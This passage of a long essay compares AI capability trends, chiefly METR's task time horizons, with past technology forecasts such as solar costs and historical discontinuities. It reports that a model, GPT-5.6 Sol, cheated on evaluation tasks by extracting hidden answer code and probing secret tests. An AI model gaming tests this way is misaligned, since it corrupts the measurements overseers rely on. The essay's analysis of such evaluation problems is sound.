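Solar panels are the best-known case of a simple trend beating official forecasts. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. The price of coal, by contrast, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over the last 150 years, with no long-term trend.

In 2009, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected that the world's solar power capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Through most of the 2010s, the agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations rose nearly every year. The agency says its scenarios follow from stated assumptions about government policy and are not forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts.

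Cost forecasts have erred in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies. Expert forecasts and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than happened.

Farmer and Lafond's own forecast for solar panels also predicted too small a fall in price. With 33 years of data, they put the chance at only about 5% that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their figures imply a middle forecast of about 27 cents a watt for 2024. That year panels sold on the international market for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 or 8 cents in 2013 dollars. This was just inside the range they gave a 95% chance of containing the price. Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss, so the price may have fallen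 further than the cost of making a panel.

Extending the curve does not always produce a good forecast. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the world's use of solar energy and found that it could reach 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. In 2024, solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people use, so solar's share of all energy was about 1.4%. That share had roughly doubled since 2021, but even if it doubles again by 2027, the extrapolation will be about seven times too high. Farmer and Lafond contrasted their extrapolation with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. At solar's recent pace, the world will reach that level about twenty years early.

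The agency underestimated solar power, and the exponential forecast overestimated it. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Prices can fall for a long time without reaching a limit, but growth in an energy source's share of supply is soon limited by grids, storage and how quickly people replace cars and boilers.

Experts have sometimes been too optimistic, too. For several decades, their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Past trends would have predicted the direction of both solar and nuclear costs better than the experts did.

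### Sudden jumps

A trend can also fail because a technology leaps ahead of it. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts finished in 2020, looked for such leaps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length, explosives and chess programs. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and one invention added 200 units after a gap of five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

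They counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over 100 years as a large one. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity. Many of these trends were so patchy that a leap was hard to distinguish from missing data, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events produced a leap that was both large and clear:

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
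|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second working transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
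| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of these leaps. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a leap in any given year. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to have leaps, so both figures are probably too high for technology in general.

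Many famous inventions did not produce a clear leap ahead of earlier trends. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling before penicillin became widely available. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

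Measuring a leap by the years of earlier progress it equals makes leaps look bigger in slow fields. Explosives had improved by a factor of about four in a thousand years, so almost any big improvement would have counted as centuries of progress. A measure that doubles every two years would have to multiply by 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a million billion, to jump ahead by a century. Chips following Moore's law could hardly have made a large jump by this standard, whatever engineers had invented, so the trend looks smooth partly because it was fast.

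How far a technology departs from past trends also depends on the curve and the measure chosen. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Allowing for this reduces its lead over the trend from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per kilogram, which would matter to a general planning an attack by bomber. But AI Impacts found no clear advance in the cost of a given amount of explosive power, which would matter to a mining company.

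Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that some leaps came from steady progress crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen did so in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone tracking progress in aeroplanes, rather than Atlantic crossing times, could have predicted this jump.

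Discontinuities also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a discontinuity should be slow to assume that the old rate will return.

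### The first version is usually bad

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the first working version of a major technology is almost always terrible, that progress is often quick both before and after that version, and that experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Korzekwa warns that he has not rigorously checked how widely these patterns hold.

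The 1858 telegraph cable fits the first pattern. It took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable stopped working within about a month. Korzekwa thinks inventors often succeed by giving up everything except the one feature they need. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser in 1960 with a simple design, while his competitors worked on harder designs that would have been more useful. The atomic bomb is the main exception, because its builders had very little uranium and plutonium and wanted a weapon straight away.

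The disagreement among experts is good evidence that engineers often begin without knowing which approach will work, but Korzekwa distinguishes uncertainty from confusion. The scientists who developed penicillin mostly knew what they didn't know. They disagreed about how stable it was and whether it could treat infections deep in the body, but they agreed that the mould made a substance that killed bacteria. Korzekwa suspects that fields whose researchers are confused rarely produce such advances, though he admits flight in 1903 may be a counterexample.

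Korzekwa took many of his cases from the search for discontinuities, so technologies that developed in small steps, like the mobile phone, are probably under-represented. He also chose technologies that succeeded. Experts must have disagreed just as much about many ideas that failed, and his list can't show how to tell the successes from the failures.

### A hundred predictions from 1967

A fairer test would use predictions made before anyone knew the outcome. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. It included pocket telephones and home computers, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

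For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge whether past technology predictions had come true. The panel judged that fewer than half had come true on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributes the higher rate to decades of exponential improvement in chips, storage and optical fibre. Many of the predicted products became possible once these parts were cheap enough, he argues.

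The panel made some subjective judgements, and all the predictions came from two authors, Kahn and Wiener. But the gap between the fields is large, and it agrees with other evidence. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) cites a 2012 review by Carie Mullins, which found that forecasts with numbers were more accurate than forecasts in words, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. Kahn and Wiener had little to extrapolate from for hibernation, because nobody had made a person hibernate for even a day.

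The result also gives a rough idea of how much to trust the path claim when it comes with a deadline. Two well-informed people listed the innovations they felt surest would arrive within 33 years, and most did not arrive in time.

### Why some technologies improve faster

Transistors got cheaper at several times the rate of solar panels, while nuclear reactors got more expensive. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation for these differences based on how many parts of a design have to change together.

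In their model, a technology consists of many components, each with its own cost. An engineer picks one at random and tries a new version, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The engineer keeps the new version only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

Suppose a component affects no others, and each new version's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half of new versions are cheaper when the current cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred is when it is 0.01. Each cheaper version still halves the cost on average, but the chance of finding one shrinks in proportion to the cost. The cost therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is now the number of attempts.

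If each change affects *d* components, including the one the engineer picked, the new versions must be cheaper in total, which is much less likely when costs are already low. Cost then falls in proportion to *t* raised to the power −1/(*γd*), where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With *γ* equal to 1, halving the cost takes the following increase in the total number of attempts:

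| Components that change together | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost reduction for each doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 21% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 7% |

If attempts rise in proportion to production, the last column is the learning rate in Wright's law. A rate of about 20% is common in real industries, and the model produces it when three components have to change together. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a machine with a million independent components can improve faster than one with fifty that all depend on each other.

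A single component that is hard to improve can also slow the fall in a technology's total cost. As the other components get cheaper, it makes up a growing share of the total. Engineers rarely manage to improve it, but when they do, the total drops sharply. McNerney and colleagues find that such designs improve in irregular steps, while designs with several equally difficult components improve more smoothly. A few years without progress may therefore mean that engineers are stuck on one component, and one can't tell from the lull alone whether they will solve it next year or never.

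Real engineers don't try changes at random, and they can redesign a product so that fewer parts depend on each other. They can also use theory to rule out most bad options, as Apollo's engineers did when they compared flight plans. The model is more useful for explaining why tightly connected designs are hard to improve than for calculating how fast a new technology will improve.

Two studies of energy technologies reach a compatible conclusion. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) sorts technologies by complexity and by how much each unit must be adapted to its site. Solar panels are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex and builders have to adapt them to local conditions and rules. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson et al., 2020) finds that technologies made in small units tend to spread faster and get cheaper faster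 than those made in large ones.

Manufacturers get much more practice making small units than large ones. In 2024 the world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar panels, or 1.2 billion panels at 500 watts each, but started up only a handful of new reactors. A panel maker can also try a new process on one production line and scrap the results if it fails. Chip factories are among the most expensive in the world, but chips have the same advantage because a single wafer carries hundreds of them.

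Solar and nuclear power differ in more than size. A faulty solar panel endangers hardly anyone, so regulators leave its makers free to experiment. South Korea's falling reactor costs also suggest that repeating one design can offset some of the disadvantages of building large plants.

### Products that did not exist yet

Every series in these cost databases begins after someone first made the product. Solar panels have a price history because researchers at Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, while fusion electricity and hibernation chambers have no price history. The good record of Moore's and Wright's laws is therefore evidence about how fast a working technology gets cheaper, but not about how long people will take to make one work, or whether they ever will.

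Forecasters also can't use a cost trend to predict what people will be able to do with the cheaper product. DNA sequencing got cheaper faster than anything else in Farmer and Lafond's sample. A forecaster could have used that trend to estimate when reading a patient's genome would become affordable, but not when doctors would be able to cure the diseases they found in it.

Trends can sometimes predict a new ability if people know in advance what level of performance it requires. For example, an intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so physics determines the speed it needs to reach a target across the Atlantic, which is at least about 7,000 knots. Grace points out that anyone who plotted the speed of rockets could have predicted roughly when they would be able to cross the ocean, and that they would then be far faster than any aircraft.

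Nobody could have used past trends to predict the progress of superconductors. Physicists took their successful theory of superconductivity to mean that no material would superconduct at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature had risen slowly for 75 years and was still below that limit. In 1986 two researchers in Zurich tried a ceramic, a type of material that hardly anyone had considered, and within two years the record was about 125 degrees above absolute zero.

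## The current AI trend compared with those histories

METR's time horizon is the AI trend that people most often compare with Moore's law. The Indian Express feature *How do you measure an AI boom?* sets METR's chart beside Gordon Moore's and reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that the line will keep rising. The strength of the comparison depends partly on how METR measures the time horizon.

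### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement then works like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
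2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *α* is higher for more capable models, and *β* measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup> minutes. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. If its odds are even on a four-hour task, they are 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task. Its 50% horizon is then four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

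The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

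In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with an enlarged set of tasks. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last two from METR's later updates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
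| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In the January release, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days measured from 2023, and every 89 days measured from 2024. Even if the trend continues, the forecast depends on which of these rates is used. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. Counting from April 2026, a model would get there at the start of 2030 at the slowest rate, in autumn 2028 at the middle one, and in late 2027 at the fastest.

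METR's choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

### Running out of tasks

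To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's task set, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months might have been a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks.

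Cheating made the problem worse. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
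|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress at the fastest of METR's rates and about two and a half years at the slowest. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from other test scores and partly from the long-term trend in AI. That was a sensible way to assess one model, but because it relied partly on the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

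On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

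### A score and a count

Unlike a transistor count, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks chosen, the people METR timed, the shape of the fitted curve and how cheating is scored.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two statisticians at Berkeley, allows a task's difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with human time instead of assuming the same rise for every doubling. The statisticians found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. A doubling of transistors, by contrast, means the same thing whether a chip starts with a thousand or a billion. The statisticians don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they see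 no reason to assume that difficulty will rise at the same rate on tasks longer than those tested so far.

Other overall scores have the same weakness, because the ranking depends on which tests they include. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable leads by 167 to 164 if the index counts only software tests.

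Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and he considers its sample of human professionals small and biased. METR agrees with his description of the tasks. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee who doesn't yet know the project, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong, because a model that can do four-hour programming tasks is more useful than one that can do only four-minute tasks, even if the exact ratio between those lengths means little.

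AI companies compete for the longest horizon, much as chip makers raced to beat their shared roadmap. But while chip makers that aimed for more transistors got them, an AI developer that aims for a higher score may get a model that is better at tests than at real work. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is an extreme case of this.

### Tests and real work

In late 2026, companies began publishing figures on how well AI did their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the time horizon is a badly misleading guide to real research. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for comparable models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

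Naam thinks that part of the gap, but not all of it, comes from whom the companies compare AI with. An expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's professionals need. Badly written tasks also make the 80% standard harder to meet. If one task in ten is impossible as stated, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this and still found a large gap.

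He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so at success rates of around a third, the length of task that AI could handle more than doubled in seven months.

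How fast AI has improved at real work depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. For a researcher who can check the results and throw away failures, it has improved about as fast as METR's long-run trend suggests, but it has improved much less for work that nobody will check. In November, Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

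### The sigmoids won't save you

In May 2026 Scott Alexander published two essays against people who dismiss the trend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that although every exponential must eventually flatten, this is no reason to expect it to flatten now. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and they mostly kept falling. Official forecasters made much the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander's favourite example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues at the Wharton business school fitted to METR's data in February 2026, with its turning point in June 2025.

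Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to 15 leading models by minimising the squared error in minutes, so a 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% error on one of 1.6 minutes. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the curve. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The S-curve's average squared error was 27 and the exponential's was 340, but the Wharton team acknowledges that this comparison isn't fair, because each method minimises a different kind of error.

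An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. In the paper's data, horizons around June 2025 ranged from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. METR had published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper, but the paper left that model out. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. Some of that rise comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by half, but 12 hours is more than two and a half times the top of the implied range.

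The team's other model, which multiplies an S-curve for language models by one for reasoning, has held up better. It put the language-model curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released that spring could not refute it. METR's tasks had also stopped giving reliable results by then. The November update is some evidence against a plateau, but it came only a few months after the two forecasts began to diverge.

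### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For example, an epidemiologist can forecast the course of an outbreak by working out how many people the disease could still infect. For someone who knows nothing about the cause, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

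The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend has lasted *t* years, will last *T* years in all, and we happen to be looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction that has passed, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next *s* years if that fraction is more than *t*/(*t* + *s*), and the chance of this is:

1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

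When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will continue for as long as it already has. The formula gives extremely long trends enough probability to make the average infinite, so the average isn't useful here.

Alexander starts the AI trend in 2019, which makes *t* seven years and the chance that it ends within two more years 2/9, or 22%. Other starting points are just as easy to defend:

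| Start of the trend | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 5 years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (neural networks transform image recognition) | 13% | 26% | 2040 |
| 2019 (GPT-2) | 22% | 42% | 2033 |
| 2024 (reasoning models) | 50% | 71% | 2028 |

Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. This favours the latest date, because METR's doubling time has been much shorter since 2024. The 50% would then be the chance of any change in the trend, including a further acceleration, so it isn't the chance of a slowdown alone.

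People may also not be looking at the trend at a random moment. Very few people plotted AI progress in 2019, and many do now. If interest in a trend grows in proportion to its age, someone who asks about it is more likely to be near its end. The chance of an end within *s* years becomes 1 − (*t*/(*t* + *s*))², which raises Alexander's 22% to 40%. Nobody knows whether interest grows this way. Even at 40%, the trend would more likely than not outlast the next two years, so the objection does little to justify confidence that it is about to flatten.

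A better reason to distrust Lindy's law is that people often know something about what drives a trend. By 2004 the clock speed of Intel's processors had been rising for 33 years, so the formula gave a 6% chance that growth would end within two years. An engineer who knew how much current small transistors leaked would have given a much higher figure and been right. Alexander accepts this, and wants anyone who predicts a slowdown to produce a model of AI progress or explain why they aren't using Lindy's law.

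### Waiting for a new paradigm

Many sceptics say that large language models can never become AGI and that researchers will need a new paradigm. In a second essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander replies that even if they are right, AGI may not be far away.

Alexander asks how big the missing breakthrough has to be. AGI will probably use neural networks, since the brain is one. Yann LeCun expects it to use deep learning but not language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years ago, so by Lindy's law the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it is sixteen. If *t* years have passed since the last such idea, the chance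 of another within *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*), which reaches one quarter when *s* = *t*/3. That gives a 25% chance of an idea as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within about five.

These are the chances of any breakthrough of a given importance, but AGI may need a particular one. If only half of the ideas as important as the transformer would supply what language models lack, the 25% falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two such ideas and researchers can't find the second until they have the first, the wait is even longer.

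Alexander answers the objection that the easy ideas have gone by arguing that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science. This resembles the history of chips, where each doubling needed more researchers than the last. His forecast therefore depends on continued growth in the number of researchers.

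He expects little delay between the next breakthrough and its use. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building bigger models, and they now have the data centres. He adds that companies have little reason to bet on new ideas while language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have.

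In the chip industry, immersion lithography spread within a few years because it used existing lasers, while extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years. Similarly, a new AI method that works with today's chips and data could spread in months, while one that needs new hardware or years of robot experiments probably could not.

### What keeps the trend going

Developers have got most of their extra computing power for training by spending more. By Korinek's figures, their spending has grown about eightfold every two years. If a training run costs $1 billion today, at that rate one would cost $64 billion in four years and about $4 trillion in eight, which is most of what Germany produces in a year. This growth rate can't last into the mid-2030s unless AI makes the world economy much larger.

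Staff growth also has limits. If 50,000 people worked on AI research and their number doubled every two years, there would be 1.6 million in ten years and 51 million in twenty. Long before then, companies would be hiring people with less and less aptitude for the work.

The growth rates that Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast give a rough estimate of how a slowdown in spending would affect AI progress. Computing power was growing about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms tripled its effect each year, so effective computing power grew 10.7-fold. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would increase computing power 1.4-fold a year. With algorithms improving at the same rate as before, effective computing power would grow 4.2-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is about 61% of the earlier rate. If growth in the time horizon slowed by the same proportion, a doubling time of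 131 days would lengthen to about 215 days.

This probably understates the slowdown, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. But it suggests that a cut in spending growth would slow progress rather than stop it. AI developers could end up like chip makers after 2012, still improving their product but paying more for each improvement.

Part of the acceleration since 2024 may be temporary. Developers began that year to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. According to Newsroom America, this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers used little computing power for reinforcement learning at first. A company that raises its share of the training budget from 1% to 50% increases the amount used fiftyfold, but after that the amount can grow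 hardly any faster than the whole budget.

### AI that does AI research

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people still had to do the research. AI may be the first technology that can do much of the research needed to improve it, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this effect becomes strong enough, AI progress could speed up even while spending and staffing level off.

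Each new generation of AI does research faster but faces harder problems, because the easier ones are already solved. Whether the process can sustain itself depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, but the next one requires three times as much research as the last. Each generation then takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If the next generation requires only 1.5 times as much research, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third under seven. Any number of generations would then fit into four years, because 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... = 4. Something would stop the process before then, but this is the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion".

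*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but thinks keeping up the pace will take exponentially more resources. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

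Two months later METR published a study of Anthropic, which had given it 11 weeks of access to internal data. Luisa Rodriguez summarises the findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and concluded that more computing power was not the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

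Anthropic set a threshold of two years' worth of progress in one year, and in August it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. That reading is much harder to defend when the models Anthropic has kept for internal use are included.

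Outsiders can't check the most important part of the study, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version. Naam says much of Anthropic's acceleration came instead from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding conflicts with METR's conclusion about computing power. METR saw data that the economists did not, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight, but one company's record over a single year is weak evidence.

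Even if METR is right, a doubling of speed doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. In the example above, research speeds up with every generation even when progress is slowing down. The process sustains itself only if AI's help keeps growing faster than the problems get harder, and it will take several more generations to see whether that happens. Physicists had the same question about the chain reaction, but they could measure *k* in small piles and watch it approach 1, while AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of *k*.

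The parts of research that AI does badly may limit how fast research can go. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If choosing experiments and judging the results took a fifth of researchers' time, and AI did everything else instantly, research would go at most five times as fast. METR's November tests suggest that models are still weak at judgement, which is also hard to train because it takes months to find out whether a research direction was good.

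AI research assistants are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. That is roughly $600,000 over 250 working days. Asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. But the agents compete with the researchers' experiments for the same sort of chips.

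OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the company document that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's researchers still set the direction of the work. For now, AI seems to be noticeably speeding up its own development, and nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether the effect is getting stronger.

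### The six questions

The human brain is still the main evidence that AGI is physically possible. Researchers know of no physical barrier to AGI comparable to the heat that limited aircraft speed. But they understand intelligence less well than engineers understood heat, so they might not foresee one.

As a measure of progress, the time horizon is more like fusion's triple product than a transistor count. It tracks something AGI will need but leaves out other requirements, such as judgement and reliability.

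AI tests are quick when a computer can check the answers. METR says its thousand or so runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but restarts and checks for cheating extend the process to at least a week or two. Training a large new model takes months, and testing whether an AI can manage a year-long project could take most of a year.

AI developers have plenty of money in 2026. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public for the first time, and revenue from customers helps pay for new models. But each generation of models costs more than the last, so the companies also depend on investors who expect revenue to keep growing. If those investors lose confidence, progress could slow while researchers still have many ideas to pursue, as happened in spaceflight after the Moon landings.

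Researchers have alternatives to language models, including the approaches that LeCun and Marcus favour. Most of these would need the same advanced chips from the same few suppliers.

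## Whether AI safety can be worked out by building and testing

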